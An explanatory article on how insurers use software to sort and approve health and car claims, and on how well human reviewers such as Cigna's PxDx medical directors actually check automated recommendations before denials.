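# Human review of automated decisions in insurance claims

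## Who decides an insurance claim, and where software enters

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss or service under a policy. Insurers receive enormous numbers of claims, most of them routine, and use software to sort and price them, approve many outright, and recommend that staff refuse others. Human review means that an employee or contractor of the insurer looks at the case before the insurer acts on the software's output. Most insurers say that a person makes every adverse decision. How much this protects claimants depends on what information the reviewer sees and whether the reviewer could realistically disagree with the software.

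Underwriters decide, before any loss, whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what price. Claims staff decide, after something has gone wrong or a doctor has proposed a treatment, whether the policy obliges the insurer to pay and how much. Public debate tends to call everyone in this process an underwriter, but neither the doctor who refuses to cover a stay in a rehabilitation hospital nor the adjuster who prices a dented door is one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters* puts the number of underwriting jobs in the United States at about 125,500, while its *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* reports 389,700 claims jobs in 2025. The two roles sometimes overlap, as examiners at life insurers may also screen new applicants for serious illness.

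### A health claim

After a scan or an operation, the hospital or doctor usually sends the claim. *How a medical claim is processed* (Southwell, 2026), published by the newsroom of Cigna, a large US health insurer, describes how Cigna handles it. The claim lists treatment codes, dates and a price. Cigna checks that the required fields are complete and that the patient had coverage. It then checks whether the plan covers the service, whether the service needed special approval, what price the provider's contract sets, and whether the bill contains errors. After these checks, the claim goes to payment, or it "pends" while Cigna asks the provider for more information.

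Software processes most claims automatically. A claims specialist handles those with missing information or complex care, and sends any that need a clinical check, such as claims for transplants, to a registered nurse or a medical director (a physician who works for the insurer). Cigna finishes 95% of claims within 14 calendar days.

Southwell's account has no step called denial, though several of the checks can end in one. A list of payers' checks on the Maryland Department of Health website shows more clearly where a claim can fail. The payer checks for a valid authorization number, an earlier claim for the same date, services the policy does not cover, and a diagnosis code that does not match the procedure. Medical review comes after these on the list, so a claim can fail before any clinician has read it.

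Denials of that sort are administrative. They depend on the terms of the plan, and an employee with no clinical training may issue them, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) notes of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the government pays to provide US Medicare benefits. Only denials on medical grounds are supposed to require a nurse or doctor. An insurer's promise that a physician reviews every denial usually covers only these medical denials.

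Former executives told ProPublica that a medical denial can cost a few hundred dollars when the claim goes through the usual steps of data entry, screening by a nurse and review by a medical director. They said Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims. These costs are the background to PxDx, a Cigna system for handling low-cost claims in batches.

### Review before, during and after treatment

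For many costly services, a health insurer decides on coverage well before the bill arrives. Utilization review, in which the insurer checks whether care is medically necessary, can happen at three points.

Prior authorization is approval before treatment. If it is refused, the patient must find another way to pay or go without, so in practice a refusal works like a denied claim. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs* count both requests for approval before treatment and requests for payment afterward as claims under employer health plans, calling them "pre-service" and "post-service" claims. Concurrent review, as the Arkansas Insurance Department defines it, takes place during a hospital stay or course of treatment. For example, an insurer may review whether a patient recovering from a fall should have another week in a nursing facility. The use of nH Predict,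 a program that predicts lengths of stay, became controversial in this kind of review. Retrospective review takes place after the care, and sometimes after payment. Traditional Medicare relies mostly on retrospective review.

Prior authorization used to be rare. According to surveys cited in the Senate subcommittee's staff report, 14% of employee health plans required it for hospital admissions in 1983, and later that decade insurers mostly negotiated with doctors and refused only 1 to 2% of requests. By 2023, 99% of Medicare Advantage members belonged to a plan that required it for some services. Those plans received more than 46 million requests in 2022 and refused about 7.4% of them in whole or in part. The staff report links the growth to computers, without which reviewing so many requests case by case was impractical.

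At each point the reviewer asks whether the care is medically necessary. Medicare covers care that is "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of an illness or injury", and Medicare Advantage plans must cover whatever traditional Medicare would. That standard is too broad to decide most cases by itself, so insurers use clinical review criteria, which are protocols and guidelines they write themselves or take from outside companies. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans may use internal criteria only where Medicare's own are not fully established. Even with detailed criteria, reviewers still have to judge some questions themselves, such as whether a frail patient who can walk ten steps is safe at home.

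A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is an adverse determination, and the patient can appeal it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set shared standards, publishes a model law for states that gives patients an independent review outside the insurer. Medicare Advantage has five levels of appeal. The insurer first reconsiders its own decision, and the case can then go to a contractor with its own doctors, a hearings office, an appeals council and finally a federal judge. In 2022, patients appealed less than a tenth of refused requests, so the original reviewer's decision was final in most cases.

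### A car claim

After a car collision, an adjuster interviews the driver and witnesses, reads the police report and collects photographs. An auto damage appraiser inspects the car and estimates the cost of repair, which the adjuster includes in the settlement. A claims examiner checks that the adjuster followed the guidelines. Once the examiner approves, the adjuster negotiates a settlement with the policyholder. If the accident looks staged, the file goes to an investigator.

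According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adjusters at insurance companies aim to save the company as much money as possible. A claimant who distrusts the offer can hire a public adjuster, who is paid a percentage of the settlement.

Insurers use software mainly to estimate damage. Programs can now evaluate photographs of the damage and calculate an amount. The bureau expects technology to take over some of this work and projects 9% fewer appraiser jobs by 2035. No physician makes the final decision, and in some states an adjuster needs no personal license because the company's license is enough. Disputes are also more often about how much to pay than about whether to pay. An estimate that is too low can hurt a claimant as much as a denial, even though nobody has formally refused the claim.

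### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of claims software follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer defines a second claim for the same patient, date and procedure as a duplicate, and the program rejects every claim that fits. Even if the rule is bad, anyone with access to it can see why the program rejected a claim.

Models trained on past data work differently. A developer supplies thousands of old cases with their outcomes, and the program fits a formula that uses the details of a new case to predict, for example, how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility or how likely it is that a request deserves approval. Nobody writes the rule, and often nobody can put it into words. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, point out that this makes a decision hard to challenge as unreasonable. They add that if the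 old cases are the insurer's own past decisions, training counts wrongful denials as correct answers.

Insurers use language models, which process and generate text, and older text-extraction tools to find facts in scanned medical records. Some insurers are also exploring automated summaries of doctors' notes. Even when these tools don't recommend a decision, they can leave out the one line in a 200-page record that would have changed it, or invent a line, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice.

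Products often combine all three. One insurer told state regulators that Cohere, a company that handles prior authorization for insurers, uses software to turn a faxed request into text, split the text into passages and pull out clinical details. Fixed rules can then approve the request based on those details. A trained model also compares the patient with past requests that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the care is medically necessary, and approves the request if that probability passes a threshold. The insurer listed no way for the software to deny a request automatically, but the clinician who handles the remaining requests works partly from material that the software has selected and arranged.

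### How many health insurers use AI

The Cohere description comes from the fullest public count of these tools, the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, which appeared in May 2025. Sixteen states required large health insurers to answer between October 2024 and January 2025. Of the 93 companies that did so, 78 (84%) were using AI somewhere in the business. The more telling answers concern particular tasks. These are the figures for the 76 companies that sell individual health insurance:

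| Task | Using, planning or exploring AI | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization management, including wellness and readmission programs | 54 (71%) | 40 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Disease management programs | 46 (61%) | 29 |
| Detecting and referring suspected fraud | 38 (50%) | 22 |
| Fast-tracking claims that show no sign of fraud | 29 (38%) | 18 |
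| Deciding whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |

Press reports have misstated the last row. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* gives it as 9 of 93 insurers, or 12%, but the 12% is nine of the 76 companies in the individual market. Five of those nine were only doing research.

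All these numbers are uncertain. Insurers reported on themselves, and some of the counts conflict. In the table, 29 companies reported having AI in production for approvals, which are only one part of prior authorization, yet only 18 reported having it in production anywhere in prior authorization. Regulators also left most fixed-rule software out of their definition of AI, so a program that automatically rejects duplicate claims may not be counted. They did not ask about Medicare Advantage, where the dispute over nH Predict arose.

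Comparisons with other kinds of insurance are even weaker. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) compares the 92% of health insurers that use, plan to use or are exploring AI with 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. But the car and home surveys defined AI more narrowly. Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the work, has also acknowledged that the time between the surveys skews the comparison, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*.

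Regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human involvement. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and another 21 answered 5%. One respondent called this "a very poorly worded inquiry" and wanted to know whether to count decisions or their impact. The objection is fair, because a single algorithm that approves routine requests may settle more cases in a day than all of a company's other models combined.

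### Software approves, a person denies

The gap in the table between approval and denial reflects a rule that insurers describe in nearly the same words. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their automated systems may only approve care, and that a physician must make any final denial on medical grounds. Several insurers told the NAIC that they hold their vendors to the same rule. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms issued denials without human oversight. Spokespeople for UnitedHealth and Cigna told Healthcare Brew that AI does not make such decisions, while Humana did not respond. Four insurers use AI in production for denials, which seems to conflict with the rule, although reviewing a request "for denial" may only mean flagging it for a clinician.

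When software wrongly approves a request, the insurer loses some money, so it has a strong reason to correct the program. A wrongful denial harms the patient, and under the insurers' own rule it can take effect only if a person approves it. Patients' protection against wrongful denials therefore depends mostly on how well that person reviews the request.

Software can influence denials even when it isn't allowed to issue them. A request reaches the physician because the program did not approve it, so the physician already has a hint that it should be denied. Mello and colleagues worry that summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and they call the result a "toothless human-in-the-loop". The Senate staff likewise warn that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to follow an algorithm even when it is only authorized to approve requests.

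Human review can fail in two different ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Even a conscientious physician can see the suggested answer first and then read the record as support for it. One insurer in the NAIC survey mentioned tools that time reviewers' decisions to detect automation bias. Rubber-stamping is formal human approval of a system's output without an independent look at the case. A reviewer who thinks the program is poor may still approve its output because the queue is long.

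A reviewer can also agree with the software because the software is right, which is hard to tell apart from either failure. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 denials, of which 950 are correct. A perfect reviewer upholds 950 of them, and a rubber-stamper upholds all 1,000. A reviewer who reads nothing and reverses 50 at random also upholds 950, but on average catches only two or three of the 50 mistakes. The perfect and random reviewers have the same agreement rate, so the insurer can't tell them apart without an independent way of knowing which 50 recommendations were wrong.

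## How software sorts claims for automatic approval or human review

Software usually processes a prior authorization request before anyone at the insurer reads it. The software either approves the request or refers it to a nurse or doctor. It cannot deny the request, and insurers present this limit as a safeguard for patients. But insurers also choose how many requests to refer, which affects how many patients receive a denial.

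### From intake to referral

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover an MRI of a patient's back. At intake, the doctor's office submits the details through a web portal, from its electronic records, by fax or by phone. In June 2025 a Medicare official said that more than half of requests still went through on paper, by phone or by fax, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*.

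Information often goes missing at this step. EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for many insurers, told ProPublica that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out something necessary. Doctors sometimes blame the reviewing company. In 2022 EviCore's largest competitor, Carelon, paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it set its fax machines to receive only 5 to 10 pages, then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault.

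Fixed rules come next. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that its "rules engine" approves requests that meet a defined set of criteria. For the back scan, the criteria might be six weeks of physical therapy and numbness in one leg.

If the rules don't decide a request, a trained model can score it. CVS has a model that approves requests with a high probability of approval "based on historical experience". Such a score estimates what the insurer's staff would decide, so past wrongful denials of similar requests lower it.

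Finally, the insurer sets a threshold, for example 90%. The software approves requests that score above it and refers the rest to staff. A nurse may approve a referred request or pass it to a doctor, who may deny it.

Even an approval may not be final. KFF Health News reports that Independent Health, a New York insurer, approved a woman's stay at an addiction treatment center and later refused to pay, and the center billed her more than $12,000. The approval letters had warned that authorization "is not a guarantee of claim payment". The insurer said that the services differed from those it had authorized and that the medical record did not support the bill.

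### When a review pays for itself

A review takes staff time, and it saves the insurer money only if it leads to a denial. An insurer that considered only its own costs would therefore refer a request whenever the chance of denial exceeded the cost of the review divided by the amount a denial saves.

Suppose a review costs $60 (all figures here are invented). Reviewing a request for a $1,200 scan breaks even when the chance of denial is 5%, so the software should automatically approve only requests with at least a 95% chance of approval. For a $240 test, the break-even chance of denial is 25%, so a 75% chance of approval is enough. Under this rule, expensive care gets more scrutiny even if the doctors who order it are wrong no more often than other doctors.

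Under the rule, almost no nursing facility stays would be approved automatically. The Senate staff report puts the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. An insurer that paid those prices and covered home visits instead of the stay would save about $12,700. A $60 review would then break even at a chance of denial below half a percent, and few models could predict an approval with more than 99.5% certainty.

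The threshold also changes the number of denials. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors request 1,000 of the $1,200 scans. If reviewers saw every request, they would deny 12 of the 600 that the software scores above 95%, 30 of the 250 it scores between 75% and 95%, and 60 of the 150 it scores below 75%.

| Software approves | Requests referred | Denials | Cost of reviews | Payments avoided | Net saving |
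|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 75% | 150 | 60 | $9,000 | $72,000 | $63,000 |
| Scores above 95% | 400 | 90 | $24,000 | $108,000 | $84,000 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 102 | $60,000 | $122,400 | $62,400 |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% increases denials from 60 to 90 because reviewers see more requests. The software denies nothing at either setting, and the reviewers are no stricter than before.

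The additional denials are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose reviewers mistakenly refuse 5% of the requests that deserve approval. If 90 of the 150 lowest-scoring requests deserve approval, reviewers wrongly refuse four or five of them, less than a tenth of the 60 denials in that group. If 230 of the 250 middle requests deserve approval, reviewers wrongly refuse 11 or 12, more than a third of the 30 additional denials. In its calculation, the insurer counts each of these mistakes as a saving of $1,200 and leaves out the harm to the patient.

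### CVS tests two thresholds

CVS ran a similar calculation on real requests. In 2019 it was developing a model to predict which hospital and other inpatient admissions its staff would approve. It trained the model on requests from January 2017 through September 2018 and tested two settings on requests from the next seven months. The "maximize savings" setting automatically approved requests where the estimated saving in staff time was always greater than the estimated cost of paying for care that staff would have denied. The "maximize auto-approvals" setting extended automatic approval until the saving and the cost were equal.

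For Medicare Advantage members, the "Maximize savings" setting produced a net gain of roughly $3.6 million, and "Maximize auto-approvals" produced a net loss of more than $400,000. CVS called an automatic approval a "mistake" if its staff thought the request should have been denied. The mistake rate was 1.5% under "Maximize savings" and 2.1% under "Maximize auto-approvals". Over nearly half a million requests, that difference comes to almost 3,000 additional approvals, which CVS estimated would add more than $8 million in medical costs. "Maximize auto-approvals" must therefore have saved about $4 million more in staff time. The mistake rate does not count denials of care that patients needed.

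The results for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, fit the break-even rule. The mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute care and 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. In a later presentation, the suggested automatic approval rate was 12.2% for inpatient requests from Medicare Advantage members overall but only 2.0% for their post-acute care requests.

CVS told the subcommittee that during the years the staff examined, it used these models only to gather and analyze data. It put the admissions model into use in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities. CVS said it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically. It projected that in 2022 software would approve 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgeries and other procedures, but only 11% of those for facility admissions and lengths of stay.

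### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore works for more than 100 insurers and reviews requests for about 100 million people. Its sorting algorithm can approve a request or send it to a nurse or doctor, but it cannot deny one. In October 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, a news service, reported that some insiders call the algorithm "the dial". Former employees say the company moved the algorithm's threshold for business reasons.

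Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests for review. It could refer every request with less than a 95% chance of approval to get more denials, or only those below 75% to get fewer. A former employee who worked on data issues said that Aetna and Cigna asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Several former employees said that EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when it needed to show larger savings. It could also approve more requests when doctors or employers complained about denials.

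Some contracts give EviCore a direct financial interest in the result, because it takes over paying for a type of care, such as MRI scans, and keeps some or all of the money left if spending falls below an agreed amount.

A Cigna spokesperson, replying for EviCore, said that it uses algorithms in some programs "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers". The spokesperson added that the teams that develop algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. Cigna did not answer questions about its own use of "high touch" plans. Aetna did not directly answer a question about the plans but said that it never automates medical necessity denials.

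Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check their claims about motives. But Cigna's reply is compatible with their account of how the algorithm works. Separating the reviewers from the business side may protect their judgment in each case, but the threshold still affects the total. A reviewer can apply the same standard all year without knowing that the company has doubled the number of requests it refers.

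ProPublica also found that EviCore had fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage in 2022. This difference is weak evidence about the threshold, because EviCore specializes in expensive and contested services, which any reviewer would probably refuse more often.

More reviews can lead to more denials even when no reviewer makes an obvious mistake, because doctors disagree about many cases. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for John Cupp, a 61-year-old man in Ohio who was short of breath. It later approved a cheaper stress test, and he died of cardiac arrest the day after taking it. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica asked about the case considered the catheterization appropriate, and the fourth would have chosen the stress test.

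Reviews can also discourage requests. In Vermont, where EviCore worked for the state's Medicaid program, requests for cardiology scans fell by 38% in just over a year. An EviCore executive has called this the "sentinel effect", and Cigna says it occurs because doctors learn about the latest evidence and order fewer inappropriate services. Doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company is so hard. Denial rates don't include the care that doctors never request.

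### The pledge on real-time approvals

Insurers have promised to approve many more requests automatically. In June 2025, dozens of them signed a six-part pledge on prior authorization, described in *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization* by their trade group, AHIP. They pledged that in 2027, at least 80% of electronic approvals with all the needed clinical documentation would come in real time. That August, insurers told state regulators that the figure was about 20%, with real time meaning within a few minutes, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025).

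An insurer can meet the 80% target while approving a much smaller share of all requests in real time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it receives 1,000 requests. Of these, 450 arrive electronically, 350 of the electronic ones are complete, and the insurer eventually approves 320 of the complete ones. It can meet the target by approving 256 of those 320 in real time, which is about a quarter of all requests. It could also raise its percentage by denying more of the requests that it refers to reviewers, because the calculation leaves out denied requests. If reviewers approved 40 of the referred requests instead of 64, the real-time share would rise from 80% to 86%, although no patient would get a faster answer.

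The industry does not always describe the target the same way. In *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (2026), Thornton, AHIP's head of policy, speaks of answering 80% of all complete electronic requests in real time, which would keep denied requests in the calculation.

Progress so far has mostly been on other parts of the pledge. AHIP says that insurers have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorization requests, a reduction of 11%, by dropping the requirement for some services. Common standards for electronic requests, which should help software approve more of them, cover 66 services and take effect gradually from January 1, 2027. Eight of the original signatories did not join the standards effort when AHIP announced it in April 2026, though one, EmblemHealth, later said it would. Medica, another of the eight, cited "a significant technical and operational hurdle".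 The head of the Medicare agency had suggested that public dashboards would track progress, but they did not exist as of July 2026.

In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers followed insurers in promising to reform prior authorization, in their case for the health plans they fund themselves (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, only a third expected the insurers' pledge to make a meaningful difference (AJMC, 2026).

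*Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, puts the part of the pledge on denials under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals". The commitment itself is only that a licensed and qualified clinician will review every denial on medical grounds, and it adds that this "reflects existing practices". It doesn't limit what software may show the clinician.

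### UnitedHealthcare's tests in 2021

Internal UnitedHealthcare papers obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations show that denials can increase when reviewers use software that can't deny requests itself. In March 2021, a company committee on utilization management heard a presentation about the "HCE Auto Authorization Model" (HCE is the Healthcare Economics department). The model sorted requested procedures into those it could "auto approve" and those it "force pended", or set aside for staff.

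The factors weighted in the model included the current denial rate for the service, the service's potential for what the company called "Fraud, Waste and Abuse", and the money that an automatic approval would save in staff time. The denial rate and the staff savings resemble the chance of denial and the cost of review in the break-even rule. Using the current denial rate can create a feedback loop. If reviewers refuse a service too often, the model will refer more requests for it, giving the same reviewers more chances to refuse it.

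In April the committee learned that initial tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the company had validated the increase by "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning evidence against the treatment. The Senate staff noted that clinicians still made the denials, but denied requests at a higher rate when they used the model.

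The company's explanation may be right. A reviewer with a 200-page record can easily miss a test result that rules out a procedure, and the decision improves when software finds it.

Deference to the software could produce the same result. A reviewer who knows that the software has set a request aside may look for a reason to refuse it, and a long record usually contains something that could serve as one. The reviewer can then cite real evidence for a denial that another doctor would have considered unjustified. Deference could also explain faster handling, since a reviewer who expects to deny a request can stop reading at the first reason to do so.

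The rate could even rise without any change in decisions if the company calculated it only for requests that people reviewed. In the example of the 1,000 scans, reviewers deny 10% of requests when they see all of them, but 22.5% of those left after the software approves the 600 easiest. The company's reference to missed evidence suggests that some decisions did change, but the minutes do not include the number.

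To tell whether the software improved detection or reviewers simply deferred to it, UnitedHealthcare would have needed doctors who had not seen the software's output to judge the cases where the two reviews disagreed. Those doctors would also have had to look for missed evidence in favor of treatment, because checking only for missed evidence against it can justify more denials but cannot reveal wrongful ones.

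In May, committee members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some rules "from auto decision to force pend". UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose steeply over the following year, but the papers do not show that the model caused this.

At the April meeting the committee had also approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, a tool that "[p]oints the clinician to significant sources of primary evidence". The minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". In internal tests it cut the time for a review by six to ten minutes. When committee members asked whether the software could introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable". That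 check can catch a passage the tool has misread, but it will not catch one the tool failed to point out unless the clinician spends some of the saved time reading the rest of the record.

### What reviewers see, and summaries by language models

CVS told the subcommittee that its reviewers could see the software's recommendations, but that it had "not directed" them to review those recommendations or base their evaluations on them. This is a weaker safeguard than telling reviewers to ignore the recommendations, and much weaker than hiding them until reviewers have reached their own view. Even hiding them would not entirely remove the software's influence, because the referral itself hints at how the software assessed the claim.

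A language model's summary could affect the reviewer more than a recommendation does, because the reviewer may read it instead of the record. It is unclear how many insurers give such summaries to the people who decide on coverage. Mello and colleagues write that there is little concrete evidence about the use of AI tools in insurance, and that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

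The clearest public examples come from work related to coverage review, rather than from coverage review itself. UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, gives call center staff an AI summary of a member's history and the relevant plan guidelines. It also condenses patients' histories into one-page overviews for clinicians who make home visits.

Cohere Health, a prior authorization company, serves 17 health plans covering 25 million people. In the Los Angeles Times' *How Clinical Intelligence Eliminates Health Plan Friction*, its chief product officer distinguishes the company's AI from general-purpose chatbots and says it turns "messy, unstructured medical records into clear insights" that support care decisions. These "insights" could be written summaries, highlighted passages or a checklist.

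Doctors also use language models, so the record may already be partly a summary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes tools that listen to an appointment, write the note and add it to the patient's electronic record, and others that draft material for prior authorization requests. A patient might say that her knee has given way twice on the stairs, and the doctor's tool might record "some instability". If the insurer's tool shortens this to "knee pain, walks independently", a reviewer who compares the summary with the note may see that the instability is missing, but won't find in either document that her knee gave way on the stairs.

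Reviewers may also find it hard to notice such errors. Mello and colleagues assessed AI tools at Stanford's health system and found that some staff who prepare insurance requests understood very little about how generative AI works and where it fails. The researchers suspect that insurers' claims staff, who often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure, have the same problem. Some tools also learn from the outputs that users accept, so an uncorrected error can make later summaries worse. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny, even if this saves less time.

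## Physicians who sign denials in batches

Patients suing Cigna allege that its medical directors signed batches of denials, prepared by a system called PxDx, without reading anything about the patients. Cigna says that the directors reviewed the claims and that its critics misunderstand the system.

### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, developed it with his team. They listed tests and procedures, each with the conditions for which Cigna would accept it. When a claim for a listed test or procedure arrives after treatment, software compares its procedure code with its diagnosis code. If the two match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial.

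Accounts differ on what the director does next. Former employees told ProPublica that directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in groups. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and estimated that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Muney also said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case, Cigna's lawyers say that a director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and can approve the denial after agreeing that the care was unnecessary.

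Even by Cigna's account, the director sees little beyond what the software has already compared. With this information, the director may be able to catch a faulty match, such as a pair of codes that the policy allows but the list omits, but cannot discover that a patient is an exception to the policy. Evidence of an exception is usually in the medical record, which Cigna's lawyers do not mention.

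The savings depend on keeping the review this short. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review, and it considered adding the test to the list. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary medical denial costs more than that, so Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims the usual way. Staff acknowledged in their presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

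### Why a mismatch does not settle medical necessity

Samantha Dababneh, one of the patients suing Cigna, had a blood test in September 2023 because her doctor wanted to rule out a vitamin D deficiency. About two weeks later, Cigna sent her a letter refusing to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". According to the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the letter indicated that PxDx had processed the claim and was signed "Cigna Healthcare" rather than with a doctor's name. Cigna admits sending a letter but denies that it failed to have a doctor investigate the claim properly.

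A doctor orders this kind of test to find out whether the patient has a deficiency, so there may be no diagnosis of deficiency to put on the claim. The office might instead enter a code for a symptom or a routine checkup. If Cigna's list doesn't pair that code with the test, the software flags the claim. The test may have been needless, the office may have chosen too vague a code, or the patient may have had a good reason for the test that appears only in the doctor's notes. The codes can look the same in all three cases. The complaint includes neither the code on Dababneh's claim nor her doctor's reasons for the test, so an outsider can't tell whether the denial was right.

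More is known about Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician who is not among the plaintiffs. He had persistent bone pain, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second medical director upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favor seven months after the test. The appeal shows that reading a patient's records does not help much if the reviewer only looks for another way to apply the rule.

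### What the 1.2-second average shows

In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

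The time spent on individual claims could have varied widely around the 1.2-second average. If directors signed most claims in a fifth of a second each, the speed the former doctor described, but gave every 300th claim a five-minute review, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. But the average does limit how many claims could have had a careful review. In 100 hours, doctors could give five minutes to 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, and only if they spent no time on the rest.

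This reasoning depends on how Cigna measured the time, which ProPublica does not explain. A timer that ran only while a batch was open would not count the hours a director had spent learning the coverage policies, though the director would have learned nothing about individual patients in those hours. Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but give no other figure in the scheduling report.

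The average also does not show how many denials were wrong, because signing a correct denial takes no longer than signing a mistaken one. If the list is good, most of the 300,000 may have been correct. The company's monthly scorecards for medical directors do not show how many were wrong either. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecards' PxDx figures count only denials, so they do not show how often a director rejected the software's recommendation.

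Appeals would reveal only a small part of any problem. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs put the figure at about 0.2%, but that comes from data on plans sold through the public insurance marketplaces, not from Cigna's records.

### Cigna's defense

Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes Cigna's public reply. The company calls PxDx a simple process that uses neither AI nor an algorithm and speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. Cigna says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when the company denies the claim. It also calls PxDx an industry-standard review, similar to those other insurers and the federal Medicare agency have used for many years.

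Cigna's lawyers add that most of its contracts with in-network doctors and hospitals bar them from billing patients for the unpaid amount. Denial letters include the reason, the coverage policy and instructions for appealing, and directors can reverse a denial if they receive evidence that the care was necessary. The lawyers also say that Cigna bases its coverage policies on current peer-reviewed research, which lets directors work efficiently. This is probably the best argument for PxDx, because if specialists have carefully decided when a vitamin D test is useful, a busy doctor adds little by reconsidering the question thousands of times a month. Muney also argued that everyone benefits when insurers refuse unneeded care cheaply.

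Some of this defense fits the available evidence. Muney said he had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that versions of it existed throughout the industry. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it uses one. The comparison with Medicare is weaker because, according to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid have a system that automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims but do not use it to reject claims on medical grounds. By contrast, Cigna (2025) admitted in its answer to the lawsuit that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

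Faster payment also can't explain the decision about the nerve test, since Cigna was already paying those claims without review. Not every disputed treatment was cheap. Randall Rentsch, another plaintiff, says Cigna used PxDx to deny injections for a pinched nerve in his neck, and that the first two rounds cost $5,014.80. Cigna denies sending the letter he says he received about the first injection. A patient in his position needs further treatment, so a denial after one injection can affect the decision to have the next, though Rentsch continued because of the pain.

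### Whether it matters that PxDx is not AI

Cigna denies in its answer that PxDx is an "algorithm." Programmers normally use the word for any fixed procedure, including looking up codes in a list. But the choice of word has little bearing on the human review, because a director who signs without looking at the patient's circumstances adds no medical judgment, whether the recommendation came from a list or a trained model.

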